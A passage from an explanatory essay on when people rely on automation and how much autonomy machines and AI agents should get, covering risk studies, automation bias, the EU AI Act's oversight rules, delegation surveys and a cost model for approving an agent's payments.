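The warning may have had more effect because the value of checking depends on how often the automation makes errors as well as on how serious an error would be. Warning people that the system makes mistakes raises their estimate of its error rate. Making them responsible gives them more to lose from an error, but that has little effect if they think errors hardly ever happen. This could also explain why Skitka's training about errors worked better than her order to verify.

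Kupfer and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is that responsibility improves performance when people must answer for how they decide, but not when they must answer only for the outcome. This fits their experiment poorly, since they had told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. The second, more convincing explanation is that people in experiments already expect researchers to evaluate them, so even the control group may have felt responsible. The same instruction might have a larger effect in an office where nobody looks at a recruiter's decisions.

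More checking also did not clearly lead to better choices. For the first job, the warned group chose an average of 4.4 suitable applicants out of five and the control group chose 4.1. For the second job, the control group did slightly better. The task was so easy that there was little room for improvement. Across all participants, those who opened more pages chose better applicants, but this may be because careful people both open more pages and choose better.

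### When acting is the dangerous choice

In three further studies, Skitka varied how dangerous it was to act or to do nothing. Students read about situations in which a computer and traditional gauges disagreed, and chose which to follow. She gave them reliability figures for both sources and changed the figures from one choice to the next.

In the first study, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft with a damaged engine. The computer indicated that one engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The nearest airport was either close or far away. The distance made no difference to the students' choices, and they generally followed the more reliable source. This is the right approach for minimizing expected losses. A distant airport makes it worse to shut down the wrong engine, but equally so for both engines, so the better choice stays the same.

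The second study put 69 students in a car that might have been overheating. One source recommended stopping immediately and the other showed nothing wrong. In a safe neighbourhood, students tended to stop, whichever source recommended it. In a dangerous one, where stopping could put them at risk, the preference for stopping disappeared.

In the third study, 61 students supervised a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. An emergency shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours. Failing to shut down an overheating reactor would release harmful radioactivity in some cases and pose no health hazard in others. The average scores imply that students shut the reactor down in about 68 per cent of choices, whether the warning came from the computer or the gauges. They preferred shutting down more strongly when radioactivity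 could escape.

Skitka calls this a bias towards action, because students often acted on a warning from the less reliable source. But acting on such a warning can be sensible when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose that a computer that is right 80 per cent of the time reports that a reactor is overheating, while gauges that are right 90 per cent of the time do not. If the chance of overheating was 50 per cent before these readings, and the two sources err independently, it is still 31 per cent after them. Shutting the reactor down is then the better choice if a missed failure is more than 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown, as it surely would be if it released radioactivity.

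The case for shutting down the reactor is weaker if overheating is rare. If it occurs on one such occasion in 100, a missed failure has to be about 223 times as bad as a needless shutdown to justify shutting down. Skitka did not tell students how common overheating was, so her results can't show whether they shut the reactor down too often.

In these studies, people responded to serious harm much as they would to a larger cost. The prospect of harm changed which mistake they tried to avoid, but they showed no overall preference for the gauges over the computer. This is compatible with Filiz and colleagues' finding that students preferred human experts, because the students in Skitka's scenarios always made the final decision themselves and never had to leave someone's safety to a machine. They also chose between two instruments, and might have responded differently if a human engineer had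 disagreed with the computer.

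## How risk-taking propensity affects the choice

Two people may agree on how often a machine fails and how bad a failure would be, yet disagree about whether to use it, because one is more willing to take risks. This willingness, called risk-taking propensity, is separate from the risk a person perceives in a situation and from the risks they actually take.

Suppose two drivers leave the automated steering on in heavy rain. One believes the car has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving its lane, and accepts this because she enjoys taking risks. The other is very cautious but believes the chance is one in a million. If both learn that it is one in 1,000, the cautious driver may take the wheel, but the risk-taker has no new reason to.

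Before their delivery game, Liehner and colleagues asked participants to rate their disposition to risk from 1 to 10, and the average was 5.5. After each set of deliveries, participants rated how safe they had felt and how risky their decisions had been.

### Measuring propensity

The simplest measure of risk-taking propensity is a single question, such as whether a person is generally willing to take risks or tries to avoid them. Questionnaires such as DOSPERT cover several areas of life, because someone who rides a motorcycle may be careful with money.

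Other measures use games. In the balloon task, each pump of a simulated balloon earns money but may burst it, which forfeits the money earned on that balloon. The score is the average number of pumps. In lottery tasks, people choose between safer and riskier bets. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) used a version with ten pairs of bets. The safer bet paid €2.50 or €1.60, and the riskier one €4.35 or €0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same for both bets in a pair and rose from one pair to the next. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier bet once that chance passes about 45 per cent, and a cautious person switches later.

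Measures of risk-taking propensity agree poorly. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, analysed 358 measures in data from 579,114 people. The average correlation between measures was 0.17. Self-ratings had an average correlation of 0.41 with one another, and games 0.20. The average correlation between self-ratings and games was about 0.1 or less, so self-ratings explain about 1 per cent or less of the variation in scores on a typical game. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.5 as the minimum acceptable correlation between measures that claim to capture the same thing.

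Random error explains only part of this disagreement. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate that real differences between people account for 61 per cent of the variation in self-ratings and 25 per cent of the variation in game results. If both measured the same trait, that much random error would limit the correlation between them to about 0.39, but the observed correlation is only about a quarter of that. The researchers suggest that self-ratings may capture attitudes while games capture behaviour, and that game results may also depend on how good people are with numbers.

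Combining many measures gives a more consistent result. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* reports that Frey and colleagues used 39 measures and found that a general tendency to take risks explained about half of the variance, while tendencies specific to particular areas of life explained the other half. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* reports that people's scores for the general tendency correlated at 0.85 with their scores six months later, a higher correlation than for any single game. Traffic and work each had a separate specific tendency, so a general score may not be the best guide to how someone will use an automated car.

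A study of automation that measures risk-taking propensity with one game can easily miss a real effect. Suppose the true correlation between propensity and reliance is 0.3. If the game has as much random error as Bagaïni and colleagues found in games, the expected measured correlation falls to 0.15, and the study would need about 350 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With a typical self-rating, the study would need about 140 participants.

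### Why caution can favour either option

In the delivery game, manual delivery paid a guaranteed profit 10 per cent above or below the machine's expected profit. If the machine earns $2,000 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, its expected profit is $1,600, so manual delivery pays either $1,440 or $1,760. A risk-neutral person uses the machine in the first case and delivers manually in the second.

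Economists represent other attitudes to risk with a utility function, which gives the value a person places on each amount of money. For a cautious, or risk-averse, person, each extra dollar adds less value than the last. One such function is the square root of the amount. With this function, the machine is worth 0.8 × √2,000, or about 35.8, while the certain $1,440 from manual delivery is worth about 37.9. She therefore chooses manual delivery, although it pays $160 less on average.

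Someone who enjoys gambles values each extra dollar more than the last. Suppose their utility is the square of the amount they receive. Using the machine then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 2,000², or 3.2 million, while a certain $1,760 from manual delivery has a utility of about 3.1 million. This person uses the machine even though manual delivery pays $160 more on average.

| Utility of an amount x | Certain payment worth as much as the machine | Choice if manual pays $1,440 | Choice if manual pays $1,760 |
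|---|---|---|---|
| √x (cautious) | $1,280 | Manual | Manual |
| x (risk-neutral) | $1,600 | Machine | Manual |
| x² (enjoys gambles) | $1,789 | Machine | Machine |

The cautious person avoids the machine here only because it is the riskier option. Suppose instead that she is still learning to drive the forklift and would earn $2,000 with probability 0.8, while using a well-tested conveyor belt would earn her $1,440 for certain. She should choose the conveyor belt, and a person who enjoys gambles should drive the forklift. The effect of risk-taking propensity on reliance therefore depends on whether the machine is the riskier option.

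Risk-taking propensity should make no difference when both options can fail and can lead only to the same success or the same failure. Everyone who prefers success should choose the option more likely to achieve it.

Risk-taking propensity should also matter less when a person makes many similar decisions. Over 36 deliveries, the machine in the example would earn $57,600 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 per cent of the average. Manual deliveries at $1,440 each would earn $51,840. Someone with square-root utility who considers total earnings should use the machine, even though she would refuse it for a single delivery. Averaging over many decisions helps little if one failure could be a disaster.

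Loss aversion, a separate attitude, means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. Its effect depends on what a person counts as a loss. If she regards the certain $1,440 from manual delivery as already hers, using the machine means taking an 80 per cent chance of gaining $560 and a 20 per cent chance of losing $1,440. That gamble is worth $160 on average, but if she counts losses double, it is worth −$128 to her, so she delivers manually.

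If the machine normally makes the deliveries, she may instead regard its $2,000 as already hers. Manual delivery then means a certain loss of $560, while the machine's possible failure means an average loss of $400. She should leave the machine on, even if she counts both losses double. A loss-averse person may therefore refuse to switch from whichever method is normal, whether manual or automated.

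People may also dislike not knowing an error rate, an attitude called ambiguity aversion. Suppose one delivery machine succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while a new one is equally likely to have a success rate of 60 or 100 per cent. Both have an 80 per cent chance of completing a single delivery, but someone averse to ambiguity would choose the older machine. Ambiguity aversion can also favour automation, because an operator facing an emergency she has never practised may know the machine's error rate better than her own.

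### Whether propensity predicts reliance

Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang (2024), in *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction*, looked for links between 28 measures of personal characteristics and how people used an automated aid. The 52 participants, all university students, had to keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick and report whether any of four photographs showed a person, who counted as a threat. There was a threat in 30 per cent of trials. An imperfect aid announced "danger" or "safe", and participants could accept this blindly or switch from tracking to check the photographs.

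Students more prone to taking risks were less likely to accept a "safe" verdict without checking it (coefficient −0.021, p = 0.012). If the coefficient is the change in probability for each point on the questionnaire, a student who scored ten points higher would be about 21 percentage points less likely to accept the verdict unchecked.

This is less surprising given that checking was risky, as blind acceptance was. Checking interrupted the tracking task, which was worth up to 10 points per trial, compared with 5 for detecting threats. Students with a greater propensity to take risks also tended to track less well, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.085).

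Decision-making style was also linked to blind acceptance. Students who tend to put off decisions were less likely to accept "safe" verdicts blindly (coefficient −0.045, p = 0.014), as were those who tend to seek guidance from others (−0.046, p = 0.047). Students who rely on intuition checked slightly more (0.075, p = 0.056). Hidalgo and colleagues describe the link between a rational style and blind acceptance as positive, but the coefficient they give is negative (−2.351). It also can't be a change in probability per point, since a probability can't fall by more than 1.

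The abstract also lists agreeableness among the characteristics associated with dependence on the aid. However, in the results, agreeableness was linked only to higher scores for detecting threats, and that link was weak (coefficient 4.286, p = 0.083). No characteristic was linked to how readily students accepted a "danger" verdict.

Chance could explain all of these results. Comparing 28 measures with the five kinds of behaviour that Hidalgo and colleagues recorded would take 140 tests, and about seven would be significant at the 5 per cent level even if none of the characteristics mattered. Hidalgo and colleagues report only four significant links with behaviour. They call the study exploratory and recommend repeating it with more people.

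Feier and colleagues provide better evidence, though it concerns delegation in general as well as automation. They had 149 participants at a German university solve ten visual logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's extra pay. The agent was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for 73. A computer drew one of the ten answers at random, and the recipient got the extra pay if it was correct.

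Before choosing, participants saw a chart of the errors made by the other people in their session or by the algorithm in trial runs. Feier and colleagues had programmed the algorithm to perform as well as the participants, so differences in delegation could not be due to one having a better record than the other.

People who were more risk-averse in the lottery task were more likely to delegate (p = 0.017). The coefficient implies that each further step of risk aversion raised the odds of delegating by about 20 per cent. People who thought they had made more errors also delegated more (p < 0.001), with each extra error they thought they had made raising the odds by about 50 per cent. More risk-averse people did not give higher estimates of their own errors, so such estimates do not explain why they delegated more.

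Risk aversion as economists define it does not explain this well either. The other participant received all of the extra pay or none of it, so cautious and bold people should both have chosen the option more likely to succeed. Cautious people may have preferred an agent whose record they had seen to their own performance, which they had to guess. If so, they were avoiding an unknown error rate, whereas the lottery task measures only how much people avoid gambles with known odds.

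People deciding for others may also have worried about their own pay, because the participant they decided for could raise or reduce it by up to €4 after they chose whether to delegate. Participants set these amounts before learning what the person had done, with separate amounts for success and failure and for delegated and undelegated work.

After failures, participants gave an average reward of €1.30 to people who had delegated to the algorithm and €0.85 to people who had used their own answers (p = 0.041). When the agent was human, the average rewards were €0.83 and €0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After successes, the rewards did not differ significantly with either agent. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

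That contrast is uncertain. The extra reward for delegating a failed task was about €0.35 larger when the agent was an algorithm, but the p-value for this difference, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.2. Participants also rewarded failures on average, so "blame" here means a smaller bonus. People don't seem to have chosen the algorithm to escape blame, since the share who delegated to it (56 per cent) was not significantly different from the share who delegated to another person (46 per cent).

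The analysis of risk aversion combines both kinds of agent, so it suggests that cautious people delegate more, but not that they prefer to delegate to machines.

### Whether automation makes people take more risks

Automation may also affect how much risk people take. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, tested this with a device that did nothing. The researchers told participants that the electrode cap they wore read their brain activity and played inaudible sounds to improve their thinking. Participants played a card game once with the device supposedly on and once with it supposedly off.

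Each round had 27 cards, one or three of which were losing cards. Participants saw all the cards for one second before the computer shuffled them too fast to follow. They then turned over as many as they dared, gaining 10 or 30 points for each winning card and losing 250 or 750 for a losing one. On average, participants expected to score 480 points with the device on and 347 with it off.

The 27 people in the analysis did not clearly turn over more cards when they thought the device was on, despite the paper's subtitle, "Anticipating cognitive augmentation increases risk-taking behavior". Those who expected the device to help them more did take more risks in that condition. Villa and colleagues did not assign these expectations at random, so people who expected more help may have differed from the rest in other ways.

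Villa and colleagues' results suggest an average of about 0.8 more cards with the device on, but are compatible with anything from 0.4 fewer to 2 more. This estimate is twice the coefficient they report because of how they coded the two conditions. They dismiss the effect as smaller than one card, but it may not have been negligible, since tripling the possible loss from 250 to 750 points reduced the number of cards by only 1.3. The size of the possible loss did not clearly change the device's effect.

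Even a clear increase would not have shown that people had become more willing to gamble. Someone who believes the device helps her follow the losing card will think each card she turns over is safer. She then perceives less risk, though her propensity to take risks may not have changed.

The game also encouraged risk-taking, because the computer put the losing cards last in 13 of every 20 rounds. In an unrigged game with one losing card, a risk-neutral player would turn over at most 18 cards, even with the largest gain and smallest loss. Participants turned over an average of 22.6 when there was one losing card, excluding rounds rigged to make them lose.

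AI advice had limited effect on risk-taking in a betting experiment. Elder et al. (2022), in *Knowing When to Pass*, asked people to decide whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games and paid them according to their results. Some received recommendations from either a more accurate or a less accurate AI, and others received none. The recommendations improved performance, but participants gave them too little weight.

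When the AI was more accurate, people more often followed its advice not to bet, but they did not follow its advice to bet more often. The payoffs already encouraged betting, so the recommendations helped mainly by showing people when not to bet. This may be why the results differ from those of the card game. Advice about a single bet can make a person more cautious or bolder, while a promise of better abilities gives her a reason to be bold in every round.

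If automation makes people bolder, they may lose some of the safety it provides. For example, if an aid reduces the chance of a mistake on each attempt by 30 per cent but its user makes 50 per cent more attempts, the total number of mistakes rises by 5 per cent. Villa and colleagues cite research by Low and Chan that links excessive reliance on scuba equipment to riskier behaviour by divers, though recklessness may explain both.

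### Propensity when errors cost more

Few studies seem to have tested whether risk-taking propensity affects reliance more when errors are costly. Hidalgo et al. and Feier et al. measured propensity but did not vary the cost of an error. Villa et al. varied the size of the loss, but they studied how much risk people took rather than whether more cautious people used the device differently.

Making every payoff in the delivery example ten times as large would not change the choices of the person with square-root utility, because the machine would still be worth 64 per cent of its prize to her. Her caution matters more if a failure threatens a larger share of what she owns.

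Suppose a person has $10,000 and her utility is the square root of her total wealth. If a failed delivery neither earns nor costs her anything, she would give up about $15 of expected profit to avoid the gamble. If it costs her $5,000, she would give up about $241. A risk-neutral person would give up nothing in either case. A higher cost of error should therefore make the choices of cautious and bold people differ more, with cautious people moving towards whichever option is safe, manual control or automation.

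The delivery game could be adapted to test this, since it already includes a rating of each person's disposition to risk and varies what an accident could harm. Half of the participants would play a version in which the machine never fails but manual delivery sometimes does. If cautious people in that version still chose manual delivery more often than bold people did, they would be avoiding the machine rather than the risk. The test would need many more people than the original 43. A sample of 43 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.42 or higher, which is as strong as the average correlation between two self-ratings of risk-taking.

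## Deciding when an autonomous system should be given control

Whether an autonomous system should be given control depends on which arrangement does the least harm at an acceptable cost. Surveys and experiments can show what people are willing to hand over to a machine, but their preferences are only part of that decision.

People prefer manual control when a mistake could do serious harm, but that preference alone doesn't show that such tasks should stay manual. The person must also do less harm through errors than the machine, or be able to catch the machine's errors in time. The delivery game met this condition by design, because manual delivery never failed. Unless the algorithm's failures were much worse than the experts', the condition was not met for the German students, who preferred human experts to a more successful algorithm. People leaned towards human control in both cases,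 so we can't tell from their preference whether the condition holds.

Preferences still deserve some weight. A patient who wants a doctor to read her scan, knowing that a program would miss fewer tumours, is risking her own health, and most people would let her, but a hospital that makes the same choice for every patient is taking that risk on their behalf. Preferences can also be evidence about how well a machine works. If experienced operators avoid one that did well in tests, there is good reason to measure its error rate again, because they may have seen failures that the tests left out.

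Inagaki lists three traditional strategies for dividing work between people and machines: give each function to whichever does it better, automate everything possible, or find the most economical division. The cost comparison for the clerk's invoices combines the first and third. But designers often apply such strategies once, to a whole task, even though the best division may differ between parts of the task or change from one second to the next.

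### Stages and levels of automation

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

A ten-level scale describes how far a computer chooses and carries out actions on its own. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 4, the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

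The clerk's program could read every invoice and compare it with the purchase order on its own, then propose a payment and wait for her approval before sending the money. The first two stages would be highly automated and the third much less so. The rule "keep high-stakes tasks manual" doesn't allow for different levels of automation at different stages. If the clerk had to read every invoice herself, she would lose accuracy without gaining any more control over the payment.

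Under the framework of Parasuraman and colleagues, a designer first considers how automation would affect the people who work with it, including their workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions. They accept a high level of automation even for decisions when the risk is low, but would keep the level lower when the risk is high and there is time to think. In their air traffic control example, the computer should go no further than suggesting an option to the controller.

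The reasoning is that a controller who sees a bad suggestion can reject it before any aircraft moves. This relies on a weaker form of the missing premise, that the controller is good enough at spotting a dangerous route, even if the computer is better at finding routes. She also has to spot the danger soon enough. Parasuraman and colleagues accept high levels of automation where nobody could do so in time, as in their example of a nuclear reactor that automatically lowers its control rods after detecting a serious fault.

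### When waiting for a person is the costlier error

Waiting for a person's approval can cause an accident even when that person's judgement is perfect. Suppose a car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour detects a stationary lorry 80 metres ahead. If the car starts to brake after a fifth of a second and slows by 8 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road, it stops after about 76 metres. If it first asks the driver for approval and she takes a second and a half to give it, the car travels 50 metres before it begins to slow and hits the lorry at about 90 kilometres an hour.

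Aborted take-offs are a harder case because stopping often only looks like the cautious choice. The trade publication AIN (2015) reported on a review of about 430 million take-offs between 1958 and 2003. Crews aborted some 143,000 of them, and 97 of those ended in a fatal accident or serious damage to the aircraft. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren’t new*, an article for pilots and flight operators, mentions a study that found almost half of high-speed aborts to be the wrong decision. Pilots often treat a burst tyre, for example, as a reason to stop at any speed. The study's judgements were presumably made with hindsight that the crews did not have.

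They also had only a second or two to decide. According to Code7700 (2019), a site for professional pilots, an aircraft needs about 500 feet more if the pilot begins stopping two seconds after V1, the cut-off speed for aborting a takeoff.

Inagaki first argued for shifting authority between pilot and computer in a 2000 paper, using a probability model to argue that the decision to stop or go should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot.

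The argument is sound for engine failures, which the model describes. But only 21 per cent of the 97 accidents in the review involved an engine failure, so a computer with authority over engine failures alone could have prevented about 20 of them at most. To prevent the others, it would have needed to judge whether an aircraft with a different fault could still fly safely. Pilots find this difficult, and a computer would not necessarily do it better.

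Airlines have partly solved the problem by simplifying the decision. *Rejected Takeoff*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, explains that stopping becomes riskier as the aircraft approaches V1. At high speed, crews therefore usually stop only for major malfunctions, such as an engine failure or fire, or for anything else the captain judges equally serious. Many modern aircraft also hold back less important alerts during this part of the take-off.

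People can keep authority over a decision without making it at the last second. They can choose the rule beforehand, when they have time to consider both kinds of error, and leave a pilot or a computer to apply it. Engineers who decide how certain a car must be before it brakes are exercising this kind of human control. It depends on how well they foresee the emergency, so the method suits emergencies that happen in much the same way each time.

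None of this justifies automating decisions that can wait. A judge can spend an hour considering a program's assessment of a defendant without losing anything comparable to 50 metres of braking distance. In such cases, the machine's speed should count in the comparison only as a saving in labour.

### What a human overseer can catch

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and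 the setting in which people use it.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery.

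Article 14 does not generally require someone to approve each action in advance, so a machine can act first in an emergency if people can supervise it and intervene where appropriate. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, however, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

A duty to make oversight possible doesn't ensure that overseers will catch mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how oversight failed with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. In the first fatal American accident involving the system, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the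 wheel. Weeks earlier, Tesla's president, who presumably understood the system's limits better than most drivers do, had written that he missed motorway exits while using Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

The American road safety regulator later examined nearly 1,000 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a role, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not keep drivers engaged enough. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles and updated their software to give more prominent alerts and to suspend automated steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The regulator opened an investigation into that update four months later.

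Kahn and colleagues conclude that a "human-in-the-loop" cannot prevent all accidents. Their cases support this, but cannot show how often human oversight works, because crash investigations leave out the journeys on which a driver corrected the car and prevented a crash. Overseers can also trust automation too little. Kahn and colleagues describe a case involving Aegis, a US Navy weapons system, in which the harm came from people's bias against the automation.

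In another of their cases, the machine's errors mainly harmed people other than those who trusted it. The British Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system and wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. Despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong, the Post Office preferred to believe that hundreds of its sub-postmasters were thieves. A sub-postmaster could lose her livelihood over a wrong figure, while the person who accepted it would lose very little. High stakes give an overseer a reason to check only if she bears some of the loss or cares about those who do.

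Oversight can also get worse with time. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, warns in a design standard that people cannot stay aware of what a system is doing if they only watch it. Without an active role, they may respond more slowly in an emergency and eventually lose knowledge and skills. Automation can therefore raise the error rate of the person who is supposed to take over when it fails. An organisation that compares its staff with a machine only before installing it may overestimate how well those staff could do the job themselves five years later.

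Warning overseers about automation bias may help, since the recruiters whom Kupfer and colleagues warned about errors opened more pages of evidence. Telling overseers only that the stakes are high may not help, given the hint of greater overreliance in Johnson's experiment. An organisation can test its overseers by inserting known errors into the machine's output and counting how many they catch. If they catch 90 per cent, the missing premise is probably true, but if they catch 10 per cent, requiring a person to approve each decision prevents few errors and mainly determines who is blamed for them.

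### What people want from AI agents

The same questions now arise for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a person, such as booking a trip or paying a bill. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) is an early survey of what people would delegate to AI. Lubars and Tan collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to reading bedtime stories. Each respondent rated one task on motivation, difficulty, risk and trust, then chose between no AI help, a human lead with AI help, an AI lead with human help, and full automation. Half answered as if they would do the task themselves. The other half answered as if they were asking someone else to do it, and did not rate motivation.

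The most common choice was a human lead with AI help. Lubars and Tan counted a task as one people preferred to automate fully if its average rating was at least 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, and no task reached that. This test was strict. Only about five people rated each task, so if four chose full automation and the fifth wanted no AI at all, the average would be 3.4, just below the threshold.

Trust in the AI's ability and in its alignment with the respondent's values had the strongest correlations with delegation, between 0.48 and 0.59. Motivation had at most a weak relationship with delegation. Among the measures of difficulty, a need for social skills or creativity was most clearly associated with less delegation. None of the three measures of risk correlated significantly with delegation after correction for the number of tests. One of them, the harm that failure would do, had a correlation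 of −0.11 among people who imagined asking someone else. With about 500 responses and such a strict correction, the survey had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.18 or stronger, so the stakes may still have a modest effect.

Respondents gave AI a smaller role in some riskier tasks but not in others. For example, AI's role was smaller in planning treatment for cancer (1.6) than for flu (2.4). But respondents considered scheduling an important business meeting riskier than reading to their child, and still gave AI a larger role in the scheduling (3.0 versus 1.8), presumably because they wanted to read to their child themselves.

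In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and chose how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it were able to do the whole task. They wanted AI to do the entire task in 25.3 per cent of responses about communication, 17 per cent about personal finance and 10 per cent about mental health.

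People were more divided over automating personal finance than its average score suggests. The share who would hand over the whole task was slightly above the overall 15 per cent, but the share who wanted no automation was also higher, at 18.7 per cent compared with 16 per cent overall. A single default setting for financial agents would therefore suit many users badly.

As in the older survey, trust was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to automate. There was no significant difference in preference based on how much a task affected the well-being of people they cared about. The confidence interval rules out a large difference, since the preference for automation would be at most about a quarter of a point lower on the five-point scale for tasks that affected others a great deal than for tasks that did not affect them at all.

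This result doesn't show that people ignore the stakes. Wheeler and colleagues estimated the effect among responses with the same level of trust. If people trust an agent less with a task because a mistake could hurt someone, as they may, holding trust fixed would hide the effect of that harm. The question was also about how much the task mattered to others, which is different from how much damage an error would do. For example, helping a friend through a divorce may matter a great deal even if no single mistake would be disastrous.

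Many respondents wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept the final decision. One wanted it to find appointment times but ask before confirming one. Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and treat it as a central finding, but only 8.8 per cent of the written answers they could classify explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or final control. Others may have taken approval for granted, since the question asked how the AI should do the task and did not mention approval. Respondents were also imagining agents rather than using them, and someone who wants to approve every step may tire of it after a week.

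Experiments suggest that people's experience with an AI on one task affects how accurate they expect it to be on the next, which is a reason to be careful with agents that do many things. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks, but for every 10 points higher that participants rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the next.

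Within a task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, requires. Whether they accepted the AI's output depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was. The paper is inconsistent about self-confidence. Its abstract reports that self-confidence reduced reliance even when beliefs were held constant, but its introduction reports no such effect.

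Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found that errors had a similarly small effect on reliance when money was at stake. They showed 577 people an AI tool that failed to draw one, three or five diagrams out of ten. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. At the success rates they had seen, that chance was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents.

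The value of the tool fell by 20 cents between the best and worst records, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants who saw the best record bid far too little, judged by that record alone. Some may have doubted their own ability to write the instructions the tool needed. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to their bids.

### Drafting a message and making a payment

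An agent may need more freedom for some actions than for others. For example, the owner of a small firm might use an agent to draft messages to suppliers and to pay their bills, assumed here to be £2,000 each. She can't recall a payment once the bank has sent it.

The agent gets 10 per cent of drafts wrong. The owner reads every message before sending it, whoever wrote it, so a bad draft costs only £2 of her time to rewrite. Writing a message herself costs £2 of effort, and she gets 2 per cent wrong. She could also approve an outline before the agent starts, which costs 50p and prevents 80 per cent of bad drafts.

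The agent gets 1 per cent of payments wrong, and each mistake loses the full £2,000. If the owner makes the payments herself, she gets 0.5 per cent wrong, and each payment takes £2 worth of effort. If she checks the agent's payments before they go out, she catches 90 per cent of the mistakes, at a cost of £1 per payment. The table gives the average cost of each action, including two versions in which the bank lets her recall a payment.

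| Action | Agent acts alone | Owner checks first | Owner does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a message | £0.20 | £0.54 | £2.04 |
| Make a payment nobody can recall | £20.00 | £3.00 | £12.00 |
| Make a recallable payment, 80% of mistakes noticed in time | £4.08 | £1.41 | £4.04 |
| Make a recallable payment, 98% of mistakes noticed in time | £0.50 | £1.05 | £2.25 |

The agent should draft messages alone but wait for approval before making an irreversible payment, even though it is ten times as reliable at payments. Manual control is not the cheapest option for either action. These conclusions hold only if the owner reads what she approves. If she catches fewer than 45 per cent of the payment mistakes, she would do better to make the payments herself. For example, if she only glances at each payment and catches 20 per cent of the mistakes, checking costs £17 a payment. The drafts are also cheap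 only because she reads them before sending. If she sent them unread, and a bad message lost her £100 of business, each draft would cost £10 on average instead of 20p.

The ability to reverse an action helps only if someone notices the mistake. Let r be the chance of noticing a wrong payment in time, R the cost of recalling it and C the loss if nobody does. The average cost of a mistake is then

rR + (1 − r)C

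The table assumes that recalling a payment costs £10 and that the owner spots mistakes in a bank statement she already reads every morning. If she notices 98 per cent of them in time, a mistake costs about £50 on average, and the agent can pay alone. If she notices 80 per cent, a mistake costs £408 on average, and she should still check payments beforehand. The agent can pay alone once she notices more than about 95 per cent. One of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted an agent to provide proof when it cancelled a subscription, which would make a failed cancellation easier to notice and put right.

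Waiting for approval can also be expensive. Having the owner check an irreversible payment saves £17 on average compared with letting the agent pay alone. If a bill falls due while she is on a flight, and paying late would cost her more than £17, the agent should pay it without her approval. The argument is the same as for emergency braking, though the stakes are smaller, and here too she can set the rule in advance.

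She could also vary the rule by amount. If a wrong payment loses the full amount of the bill, and the error rates and the cost of checking stay the same, approval is worth its cost only for bills above about £111, so the agent could pay smaller ones without approval.

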